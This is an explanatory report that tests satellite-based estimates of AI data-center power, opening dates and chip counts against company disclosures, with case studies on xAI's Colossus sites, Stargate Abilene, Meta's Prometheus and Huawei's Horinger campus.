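Epoch AI also claims more generally that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish news report on the database, gives an earlier and slightly wider range for the true value, from 66% to 150% of the estimate.

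Epoch AI's current range is still wider than its errors on the reference sites, so it evidently expects to do worse elsewhere. If its claim is right, its estimates for about 20 of the 99 sites in its database are off by more than a factor of 1.4. Checking that would take dozens of later disclosures, and only a handful exist.

### Colossus 2 before the share sale

The best natural test so far is Colossus 2, because its owner had to describe it to investors. SpaceX became the owner when it acquired xAI in February 2026, and then prepared to sell shares to the public, which required filing a registration statement called an S-1. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a social media post.

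Several estimates and statements preceded the filing:

| Date | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the site opened | Musk | Target of 1 GW |
| September 16, 2025 | Ontiveros and colleagues | 119 chillers on August 22, with about 200 MW of cooling |
| Late 2025 | Musk, cited by Epoch AI | 110,000 GB200 chips operational |
| January 17, 2026 | Musk | 1 GW, rising to 1.5 GW in April |
| January 19, 2026 | Epoch AI | About 350 MW of cooling |
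| June 1, 2026 | SpaceX | 210 MW of "compute power" for the first 110,000 chips |

Musk's target, reported in 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power*, was a plan, and analysts couldn't use it to work out the size of the first stage. The chiller count therefore came before any company figure for installed power. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) published the count in *xAI's Colossus 2*, in SemiAnalysis' newsletter, more than eight months before the S-1. Epoch AI's count of 121 chillers in a September 8 image agrees with theirs, and both teams put the capacity at about 200 MW.

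The chip count is less useful as a test. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that 200 MW was enough for roughly 110,000 chips, the number SpaceX later disclosed, but they didn't explain how they got it. They could have calculated it from the power capacity, since at SemiAnalysis' figure of 120 kW for a rack of 72 chips, 200 MW would run 120,000 chips, or about 110,000 after an allowance for switches and other equipment. They could also have heard the number from a supplier or the company and checked that the chillers were sufficient.

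Epoch AI's chip count for the first stage was not independent of the company either. According to Jacobs, Epoch AI's early entry for the site already cited Musk's statement that 110,000 GB200 chips were operational.

### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists four groups of chips at the two Colossus sites with their "compute power". The last two columns are calculated from its figures:

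| Group of chips | Number | Compute power | Power per chip | IT power if compute power means server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | About 100,000 H100s | About 130 MW | 1.30 kW | 148 MW |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 1.91 kW | 239 MW |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 2.00 kW | 251 MW |
| Colossus 2, next phase (expected) | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | About 1.8 kW | 456 MW |

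The filing's glossary doesn't define "compute power". Epoch AI believes the term covers only the servers, so it multiplies the figure by 1.14 to include switches and other equipment. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, this gives 210 × 1.14, or 239 MW of IT power.

The power per chip supports this reading. Epoch AI's factors give 1.84 kW for a B200 with its share of the server, and 2.09 kW if its share of the other equipment is included. SpaceX's 1.91 kW is closer to the first. SpaceX must also have been counting single chips, because two-chip modules would need about twice as much power each.

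The glossary gives some evidence against this reading, because it defines "compute" as infrastructure that includes networking and storage, which would make compute power the same as IT power. The H100 cluster doesn't settle the question, because its 1.30 kW per chip lies halfway between Epoch AI's server and IT figures. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power on the more likely reading, or 210 MW if compute power and IT power are the same.

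Ontiveros and colleagues estimated 200 MW of cooling, which is 84% of the disclosed 239 MW. But a site's cooling capacity should exceed its IT power. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, the chillers would support only 167 MW of IT power. That is 70% of the disclosed figure, just outside Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, and 79% of 210 MW.

An estimate based on the chillers alone would have been the right order of magnitude but too low. xAI may have run the chillers at a more favourable temperature than the estimate assumed, or added more cooling before all the chips were running. SpaceX gave no opening date for the cluster, but Epoch AI matches it to an image from October 19, two months after the image in which SemiAnalysis counted the chillers.

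### The dispute over the gigawatt

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". News outlets repeated the claim. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*, a German report published two days later, said about 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips were already in use.

Epoch AI replied the same day that the site would probably not reach 1 GW until May. According to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Epoch AI put the site's cooling capacity at about 350 MW, which it said was too little to run 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, when chillers can remove more heat.

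Errors in the cooling model could not explain the gap. At 2.09 kW each, 550,000 chips need about 1,150 MW of IT power, more than three times the cooling capacity that Epoch AI could see. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be up to twice the model's result, but that would still be only 700 MW.

SpaceX's S-1 supports Epoch AI's side of the argument. In June, the company listed only two clusters at Colossus 2 as online, with 220,000 chips and 430 MW of compute power. Even if both had been running in January, the site would have had about 490 MW of IT power, or 686 MW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. More than four months after Musk's claim about Colossus 2, the filing listed approximately 1.0 GW of compute power for Colossus 1 and 2 combined.

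Musk's post said the site was operational and would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April, which doesn't fit either of the two readings that would make his claim easier to defend. One is that he meant the design. The S-1 uses "gigawatt-scale" for facilities designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more, and calls Colossus 2 part of such a cluster. The other is that he meant the total facility power of both sites combined, which might have been close to a gigawatt.

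The filing isn't enough to confirm the 350 MW figure, because SpaceX says that it brought the second cluster online in 64 days but not when the cluster opened. If the 64 days began when Epoch AI thinks the first cluster opened, both clusters would have been running by late December, and 350 MW of cooling would have been far too little for them.

Evidence about the power supply makes this unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that Colossus 2 had 0.4 GW of generating capacity in January. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support about 286 MW of IT power, enough for the first cluster but not both. Epoch AI's current timeline has the second cluster running in April.

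On September 25, 2026, Musk said that 550,000 chips were working at Colossus 2. News reports in January had said that the same number were already in use, so that figure was most likely a plan at the time.

### Why the later figures are no longer a test

Epoch AI has since built the disclosures in SpaceX's S-1 into its estimates, so its timeline now matches the filing perfectly. On August 12, 2026, it gave Colossus 2 successive IT power levels of 239, 490 and 946 MW. Adding up SpaceX's compute power figures for each stage and multiplying by 1.14 produces exactly these numbers.

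Epoch AI still uses images to check whether the equipment is there. It calculated that in June 2026 the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. These results are 5 to 10% below 946 MW, a figure Epoch AI already knew. An analyst who knows the figure in advance may unintentionally choose fan speeds and overheads that bring the result closer to it.

The 946 MW also includes the next phase, which SpaceX described on June 1 as expected. SpaceX gave a total of 1.0 GW for both sites. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300 MW of server power, which leaves about 700 MW for Colossus 2, or 800 MW of IT power. Part of the next phase must therefore already have been running. Epoch AI counted the whole phase from June 15, which was correct only if xAI finished the rest within two weeks or had understated the total.

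By the autumn, the estimate may instead have been too low. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed 946 MW on November 6. That corresponds to the 440,000 chips in the S-1, a fifth fewer than Musk claimed in September. Epoch AI later raised its figure to 1,246 MW, which removed most of the discrepancy.

### Other comparisons

Epoch AI gives 139 MW of IT power for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1. SpaceX's S-1 gives 130 MW of compute power. Epoch AI's figure is 7% too high if those 130 MW cover all the IT equipment, but 6% too low if they cover only the servers, which would correspond to 148 MW of IT power. Epoch AI evidently didn't take its figure from the S-1, or it would be 148 MW.

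A second check became possible in May 2026, when the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 and announced that this came to more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had estimated 340 MW and 230,000 chips. Ontiveros and colleagues had estimated about 300 MW in September 2025, without specifying the kind of megawatt.

Epoch AI's estimate looks up to 13% too high, but Anthropic gave a minimum and didn't say what its megawatt figure covered. If it was server power, the comparable Epoch AI figure would be 298 MW. The chip counts came from Musk, so the comparison mainly tests the assumed power per chip.

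Turbine counts are easier to compare because they need no conversion. Cleanview estimated from satellite images that 59 turbines stood at the Southaven power plant in mid-May 2026. The inventory made public in the NAACP's lawsuit listed 57 on May 15. The difference is small, and Cleanview's count may come from a slightly different day. Cleanview may also have known of the inventory when it made its estimate.

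The clearest failure was Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate for Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 412 MW of IT power, twice the true figure, because it counted four buildings as open instead of two. It had the size of each building right. The Fairwater mistake was larger, but Epoch AI had no disclosed figure to compare it with.

Cost estimates may be further off than power estimates. Epoch AI's cost model assumes construction costs of $12 million per megawatt of IT power at every site. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure as* reports that an earlier draft of the S-1 gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. SpaceX removed that number before filing but kept a claim that its construction costs were considerably lower than industry benchmarks.

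SpaceX's figure and Epoch AI's construction estimate may not cover the same items. xAI started with an existing warehouse, and much of its generating capacity comes from rented turbines, which the company might not count as construction. If SpaceX's figure includes everything in Epoch AI's construction category, the first two clusters cost about $1.2 billion to build, not the $5.9 billion Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI's total of $18.6 billion, which includes the servers, would then be about a third too high.

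The table below compares each estimate with the figure disclosed for the same site. A range means the result depends on which kind of megawatt the company meant or on the cooling overhead.

| What analysts estimated | Estimate | Disclosed figure | Estimate as a share of disclosure | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | About 200 MW of cooling (Ontiveros and colleagues) | 210 MW of compute power (SpaceX) | 70–95% | Different kinds of megawatt; disclosure undated |
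| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 139 MW of IT power (Epoch AI) | 130 MW of compute power (SpaceX) | 94–107% | Chip count came from the company |
| Colossus 1, whole site | 340 MW of IT power (Epoch AI) | More than 300 MW (Anthropic) | At most 113% | Chip count came from Musk; disclosure is a minimum |
| Southaven turbines, May 2026 | 59 (Cleanview) | 57 (court inventory) | 104% | Unclear which figure came first |
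| Stargate Abilene, April 2026 | 412 MW of IT power (Epoch AI) | 200 MW (Oracle) | About 200% | Few; the estimate was wrong |
| Colossus 2, construction cost per megawatt | $12 million (Epoch AI) | $2.7 million (draft S-1) | About 440% | May cover different items; SpaceX removed the figure |

Five of the six comparisons concern xAI, which is an unusual test of the methods because so much about it is public. Its owner posts chip counts, its turbines led to a court case, and a share prospectus described its data centers after its sale to SpaceX. Analysts could therefore correct their estimates as they went along. They have fewer chances to notice mistakes when a company discloses nothing, so errors at such sites are probably larger.

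The Colossus 2 result also covers only one type of cooling equipment, chillers, so it doesn't show how accurate estimates are for sites with cooling towers or air-cooled condensers.

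## How well can an opening date be forecast from the state of construction?

Epoch AI's mistake at Stargate Abilene in April 2026 was about timing. Analysts can follow a data center's construction but can rarely see when it starts operating, so they forecast its opening from how long earlier buildings took to open from the same stage of construction. These forecasts have usually been a few months too early, and the errors have been much larger where a site was waiting for a power plant.

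### The stages and how long they take

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding (the outer walls), cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning (testing before normal use). It gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from first concept to commissioning, so Khazna's first announced schedule of 15 months for Ajman was ambitious. The foundations are worth examining while they are visible, because they may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

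Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates the early stages at a site 20 km from Abilene. The last row is a projection that Epoch AI published in June 2026:

| Date | Stage at Shackelford | Months since clearing began |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| January 18, 2026 | Layout of five buildings visible; steel starting on Building 1 | 5.5 |
| April 14, 2026 | Steel rising on three buildings; roofing under way on Building 1 | 8.5 |
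| January 1, 2027 | First computing capacity opens (projection) | 17 |

About half of the construction time comes after roofing begins, and much of the work in that period is indoors. Abilene's Building 1 took 16 months from clearing to opening. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction, when the structure first rises above its foundations, and says this is the fastest it has measured.

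A company that starts with an existing building can skip most of the stages. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days inside a closed Electrolux factory. It also cites a SemiAnalysis comparison in which Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 MW, while large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15. Bisnow added that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months later. By Epoch AI's timeline, it reached a gigawatt about eight months after the first cluster opened.

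### From a finished roof to an opening date

Epoch AI assumes by default that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete. That allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the date until it sees evidence of both.

Epoch AI's own timelines suggest that 150 days is too short:

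| Building | Image with finished roof | Opening date (Epoch AI) | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Building 16 | September 26, 2025 | March 23, 2026 | 178 |
| New Carlisle, Building 11 | May 10, 2025 | December 23, 2025 | 227 |
| Prometheus, Building 5 | June 1, 2025 | January 18, 2026 | 231 |
| Abilene, Building 4 | September 26, 2025 | May 23, 2026 | 239 |

Both ends of these intervals are uncertain. Workers may have finished a roof weeks before the image that shows it, and a building may have opened before Epoch AI noticed. Abilene is the most certain case, because Oracle's post of April 22, 2026, implies that Building 4 was not running 208 days after the image of its finished roof. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI dated the first two openings to six and eight months after the roofs were finished.

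Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle make a good worked example. Roof work was still under way on February 9, 2026, and the roofs were finished in the next image, from June 3. Suppose the buildings open between 150 and 239 days after the roofs are done:

- The earliest date is February 9 plus 150 days, or July 9, 2026.
- The latest date is June 3 plus 239 days, or January 28, 2027.

The range is more than six months wide, and a large part of it comes from the gap between images. One more image in mid-March, if it had shown finished roofs, would have brought the latest forecast opening date forward to about November 9.

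Epoch AI's date of October 19 is near the middle of the range, but Epoch AI assumed that workers finished the roofs about a month after December 23, although its own February image shows them still at work. Its June table still gave an opening date of June 21. No one has publicly confirmed the October date, so it is not evidence that the rule works.

Forecasts are less reliable before a building has a roof. Epoch AI forecasts March 2028 for Buildings 19 to 32 at New Carlisle by assuming they will take 22 months, as Buildings 1 to 16 did from a similar state. The first seven of those 16 opened after about 13 months, so some of the new ones could open in mid-2027. The starting point is also unclear, because Epoch AI reports in its entry that several foundations were visible in May 2026, but also that the land was bare on June 3.

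Empty land is the weakest basis for forecasting an opening date. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the next building at Omaha after Building 3 to open in January 2027. By September it expected January 2028, after an image from May had shown that construction had not started.

### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five campuses would pass 1 GW of total facility power. It put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it tracked. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

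Epoch AI now reports IT power, so scoring the forecasts requires a conversion. The table below uses Epoch's default peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for xAI and Abilene. It measures each miss from the last day of the forecast month, the most lenient choice.

| Campus | Forecast | Total facility power at the end of that month | Passed 1 GW | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
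| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 751 MW | March 23, 2026 | Just under 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 MW | By June 15, 2026 | Up to 3.5 months |
| Fayetteville (Fairwater, Georgia) | March 2026 | About 380 MW | Not by late November 2026 | At least 8 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 442 MW | July 2027 (projection) | About 13 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 577 MW | November 1, 2026 (estimate) | 3 months |

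All five sites were late, and the three that have passed a gigawatt were late by two to three and a half months. Adding three months to every forecast would have put those three within about six weeks of the actual dates, but the forecasts for Fayetteville and Prometheus would still have been far off.

Ignoring the change of definition would give different scores. Measured by IT power, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in October 2026, nine months later than forecast, and Abilene's eight buildings will not reach 1 GW.

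The evidence for the dates varies. Cleanview's own satellite analysis also has New Carlisle passing 1 GW in March 2026. For Colossus 2, SpaceX's June 1 filing implies about 800 MW of IT power, or 1.1 GW in total, so the site probably passed 1 GW before June 15. Epoch AI's timeline goes from 686 MW in April to 1,324 MW in June, so it can't narrow the date further. Epoch AI's January 2026 revision, which moved the date to May, was much more accurate than its first forecast.

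Oracle's figure of 618 MW of IT power at Abilene on September 10 means about 865 MW in total, so the forecast had missed by at least six weeks. The November date depends on the extrapolation for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI dates the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23, but Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still not online in June. Building permits had given March as the planned completion date.

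The Fayetteville forecast was wrong partly because it overestimated the site's capacity. The first building opened in October 2025, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports. But Epoch AI's June table shows the site's computing power doubling only on June 14, 2026, so the site probably had about half of its present capacity in March. Even all four buildings would draw only 763 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI had warned that the site was a borderline case. In late November 2026 it still listed the site at 636 MW of IT power, which would be 954 MW in total even with 50% overhead, the top of its usual range.

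Prometheus was late because it had no power. By mid-May 2026 Meta had put up most of its fabric-clad halls, but the gas plants meant to supply them were not ready. The projection that the campus will pass a gigawatt in July 2027 assumes a peak PUE of 1.2. At 1.4, it would do so in January 2027, still seven and a half months late.

Epoch AI was slow to notice that it had overestimated Prometheus's computing capacity. Its June table ranked Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center from May 28, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, gives the site 419,000 for the same period, and on the revised figures it was never the largest.

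### Why a finished building may not be running

The outside of a building doesn't show whether the chips have arrived or whether they are connected and tested. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks to Building 1 in June 2025, while contractors were still fitting out the interior. Epoch AI allowed three months for 50,000 chips to arrive and start running, so its estimated opening date depends on that assumption as well as on the image of the finished building.

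An image also can't show whether electricity is flowing. The last six tents at Prometheus looked complete on August 31, 2026, so the 150-day rule would have them open by late January 2027. Epoch AI instead expects July 2028, when the power plant for those tents is due. Analysts therefore need the plant's schedule as well as the image, and documents can give different dates. For the two plants due sooner, Epoch AI found documents giving the third quarter of 2026, November 2026 and "late 2026", and settled on November 30.

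Companies add to the uncertainty because they define "operational" differently. Some use the date a site first draws power, and others use the date a group of chips comes online.

Epoch AI's database can also show a forecast as fact. The field for a site's current power uses the latest entry in its timeline as of the current date, so a projected increase counts as current once its date has passed. Epoch AI's later ranking gave Prometheus 676 MW of IT power, the same figure it had projected for November 30. To know what analysts have observed, a reader needs the date of the last image.

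### Signs that a site is running

A site in use looks much like one that is finished but not in use, so the Federation considers satellite images better for tracking construction than for tracking activity. Cars suggest only that staff are there, and construction can continue after a site opens.

Vapour is a better sign. Cooling towers release warm, humid air that condenses into a white plume on a cold day. A plume shows that a tower is removing heat, but a tower can also run without one in warm, dry weather. Vapour would have been little help with the five forecasts, because Abilene, Colossus 2 and Fayetteville have chillers or air-cooled condensers instead of cooling towers, and New Carlisle has no visible outdoor cooling.

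Blurred fan blades also indicate activity, since the blades of a stationary fan look sharp. Satellites are poorly suited to detecting this blur because their exposures are so short. If a blade tip moves at 50 metres a second and the exposure lasts two thousandths of a second, the tip travels 10 cm, a third of a pixel in a 30 cm image. Drone video shows the movement directly.

Heat is the most direct of the three signs. On August 31, 2026, the company RAAD filmed Prometheus with an infrared camera on a drone. The roof vents of four of the six tents were bright, so about 67% of the group was running. At the gas plant next to them, turbines with a combined rating of 138.8 MW were running, or 69% of the plant's 200 MW. The two shares are close, and Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site from 368 to 471 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the additional 103 MW would need about 124 MW in total,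 which the running turbines could supply.

SatVu sells a similar service from orbit. In its image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine, released on December 16, 2025, active chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out from dormant ones. The resolution is 3.5 metres, so a row of chillers is visible, but a 5.5-metre cooling tower fan would be less than two pixels wide.

The image shows that the method can distinguish working equipment from idle equipment, but not whether SatVu can date an opening. The release gives no date for the image. The release came out three months before SatVu launched its March 2026 satellite, so an earlier instrument must have taken the image.

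In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors that heat often reveals an opening days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim and gives no example of a date that a company later confirmed. It also promises monitoring in all weather, although cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. Warm chillers don't prove that AI chips are running, because engineers often test cooling with electric heaters before the servers arrive.

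### Delayed projects and projects that haven't started

Much of what delays a project happens away from the construction site. Cleanview describes two cases among the data centers of OpenAI's partners:

- **New Mexico:** In March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to Project Jupiter, a site with 2.45 GW of planned fuel cells.
- **New Jersey:** Opponents have repeatedly blocked an air permit for 400 MW of engines at a site that Nebius is building for Microsoft.

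Epoch AI cites financing, equipment shortages and local politics as factors that can affect when a data center opens. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, has banned future data centers, for example.

Power source alone doesn't explain which sites run late, since private power plants delayed Prometheus but helped xAI. Cleanview argues that building private plants has slowed OpenAI down, and points out that New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt first. But New Carlisle took 25 months from when Amazon began clearing land in February 2024, while xAI's Colossus 2, which runs almost entirely on its own turbines, took less than 16 months from the first clearing.

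Images are more reliable for showing that a site can't open soon. At Fermi America's Project Matador, Cleanview saw no data center buildings going up in April 2026. Fermi called the first stage complete, but it may have meant earthworks, and Cleanview's account also advertises its own tracker. Still, if no one has opened a data center less than 12 months after starting vertical construction, a conventional building there could not open before April 2027.

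By February, Sightline Climate had found no signs of construction for some of the capacity due in 2026. By the same reasoning, none of that capacity could open before 2027 unless the developers used tents or existing buildings.

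## How are sites mapped in China and the Gulf, where few filings are public?

An analyst studying an American site can usually check an image against an air permit, a tax vote or a utility's plans. Such records are harder to obtain in China and the Gulf states, so estimates there depend more on images, company statements and what local officials choose to announce.

### Chinese records

Data centers in China still leave written records. The developer registers the investment with local planning officials, and a large project goes through an environmental review and an energy-saving review. State-owned customers buy servers through tenders, and some operators are listed on a stock exchange and file disclosures.

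| Record | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Project registration | Investor, location, planned spending | Developers register projects they never build |
| Environmental review | Buildings, generators, cooling equipment | It may cover several phases |
| Energy-saving review | Expected electricity use per year | A yearly total says little about the peak |
| Procurement tender | Number and type of servers, delivery date | The buyer may change or cancel the order |
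| Local government news | Ceremonies, completed buildings | Officials have reason to report progress |
| Stock exchange filing | An operator's capacity and customers | Totals may combine many sites |

Analysts convert a site's yearly electricity use to megawatts to compare it with other estimates. A site that uses one billion kilowatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year draws an average of 114 MW. If it ran at 80% of its capacity on average, its total facility power capacity would be about 143 MW.

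Some Chinese government websites don't open from abroad, and translation can introduce errors. Horinger, a data center hub in Inner Mongolia, is also spelled Helingeer, so a search for one name can miss documents that use the other. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (*wan*), and a translator who mistakes the unit for a thousand will understate a site's size tenfold. Official statistics count "standard racks" of 2.5 kW, so a single 120 kW rack of AI chips would count as 48.

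Units of computing speed cause similar trouble. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official national total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The total is for 16-bit numbers and equals the capacity of about 800,000 H100s. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so an analyst who mistook the total for an 8-bit figure would get about 400,000.

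The official total is also hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Tao cites a forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s, or 7% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide around that time. But Tao also cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has about 15% of the world's AI computing power. The two figures may cover different facilities, and neither helps assign capacity to particular sites.

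One large attempt to map the Chinese buildout was the *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) by Strider, which sells intelligence drawn from public data, and SCSP, an American think tank. The report identified 856 organizations involved in China's AI data centers and more than 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity, seven times the government's 2025 target of 105. The official figure of 788 EFLOPS is similar but does little to confirm that total, because it describes capacity that existed, while the report counted capacity that developers had planned. The two totals may also use different number formats.

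Strider and SCSP also cite a government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. An analyst can use such a list to decide where to look, but then needs images to check which of the projects exist.

### Four buildings at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of its main AI data centers at Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power with very few documents.

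Cottier and Bye first had to decide which buildings to count. The campus has West, South and North zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so roof area can't distinguish them, but their cooling equipment differs. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone have many more cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. None of this equipment had changed for at least six months, so the northern buildings were probably not just waiting for more equipment to be installed. AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left out the North zone.

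Four buildings appeared complete, two in the West zone and two in the South. Epoch AI used its cooling model to estimate their total IT power at 286 MW.

*Huawei Horinger*, the site's page in Epoch AI's database, lists lower figures of 170 MW in operation and 216 MW once the fourth building opens. They are lower because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the share of racks reportedly occupied in the Horinger New Area, about 76%. Multiplying 286 MW by that share gives 217 MW.

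| Building | Evidence | Opening date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Moving fans, June 2025; vapour, March 2026 | June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | Moving fans, parked cars | May 12, 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | Moving fans | August 18, 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | Completion filing, about September 23, 2026 | December 22, 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
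| 6 (South) | Under construction | February 17, 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The figures are from November 6, 2026. The last two columns show what each building adds to the site's total. Building 5 adds nearly twice as much power as Building 1, 2 or 4.

A satellite's exposure is too short to blur a moving fan blade, but many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so the blade leaves coloured "ghosts" around the fan. Water vapour above the cooling towers at Building 1 also suggests that the building was operating, since Inner Mongolia is cold enough in early March for vapour to be visible. Neither sign shows how many servers are running. In March there was still a crane over Building 4 and no vapour above its towers, so Epoch AI did not count it as open until May.

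The images of Building 2 can be compared with a local document. An image from June 7 showed a finished structure with construction equipment still around it, and by August 18 there was little activity left. In September the local government announced that the building had passed a "completion acceptance filing", which it called a critical step toward operation. This confirmed that the structure was finished, as the images had suggested. Epoch AI read the announcement as the end of construction and allowed three more months for installing servers, though a careless translation could make it sound as if the building had opened.

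### From Huawei's sales to a chip count

Huawei has not published how many chips are at Horinger. Its documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are designed mainly for training and running large models, so Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei's own Ascend chips fill the racks. To estimate which Ascend chips these are, they use Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assume a four-month lag between sale and use, a month longer than Epoch AI usually assumes. On these assumptions, Building 1 has mostly the Ascend 910C, with some of the older 910B, and the other buildings have only the 910C.

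The three running buildings hold an estimated 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, which implies 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the site's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

This is a wide interval, and it's possible to see roughly where the width comes from by changing one assumption at a time:

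| Assumption | Epoch AI's choice | Alternative | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 76% | 100% | 107,000 |
| Rack occupancy | 76% | 50% | 53,000 |
| Cooling model | 224 MW before occupancy | Off by a factor of 1.4 either way | 58,000–113,000 |
| Power per chip | 1.5 kW | 1.8 kW | 68,000 |
| Share of power used for AI chips | All of it | Three quarters | 61,000 |

No single change moves the estimate to either end of the interval, but two errors in the same direction bring it close to one end or past it. If the cooling model's estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4 and every rack were full, the site would have about 149,000 H100-equivalents. If the model's estimate were too high by the same factor and a quarter of the power went to ordinary servers, the site would have 43,000.

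The occupancy rate is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. It covers the whole New Area, including ordinary data centers, and an occupied rack may not draw its full power. New AI buildings might fill up faster than average, or more slowly if Huawei is short of chips. Cottier and Bye say the campus probably serves a diverse set of users, so the last row of the table is plausible.

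The estimate passes a rough check against supply. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Allowing for a four-month lag, Horinger would have used about 11% of them by August, which is plausible for a flagship site. The check isn't independent, though, because the choice of chips for the model was based on the same sales data.

The number 141,000 also appears in Epoch AI's database, but there it is the projected capacity for early 2028, when Building 6 should open. Local reports say that building can hold 100,000 AI chips, and Epoch AI assumes they will be Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. At 76% occupancy, Building 6 would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100-equivalents, so it would provide less computing per megawatt, measured by 8-bit speed, than the buildings already open.

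The opening date for Building 6 is an average of two guesses. One is based on earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and the other on a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus, which is expected to take 550 days. One report suggests the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings under a second phase, but Epoch AI calls that phase unconfirmed and doesn't include it.

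### How large is Horinger compared with other sites?

Cottier and Bye describe Horinger as probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They searched the country's main hubs broadly, examined several leading candidates in depth and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it: Huawei's site in Wuhu and the operator VNET's site in Ulanqab, which, like Horinger, is in Inner Mongolia.

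On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI published the full Horinger report and cut its estimate of Wuhu's computing power to 53,000 H100-equivalents. That puts Wuhu well behind Horinger, although Wuhu has more IT power, 197 MW against 170 MW. The interval around Horinger's estimate is so wide that the order of the top three could easily change again.

An undiscovered site could change it too. Epoch AI looked in the hubs, where data centers cluster, and could have missed a large campus elsewhere. Chip supply doesn't rule one out, since the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March would fill more than eight sites like Horinger, and Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips.

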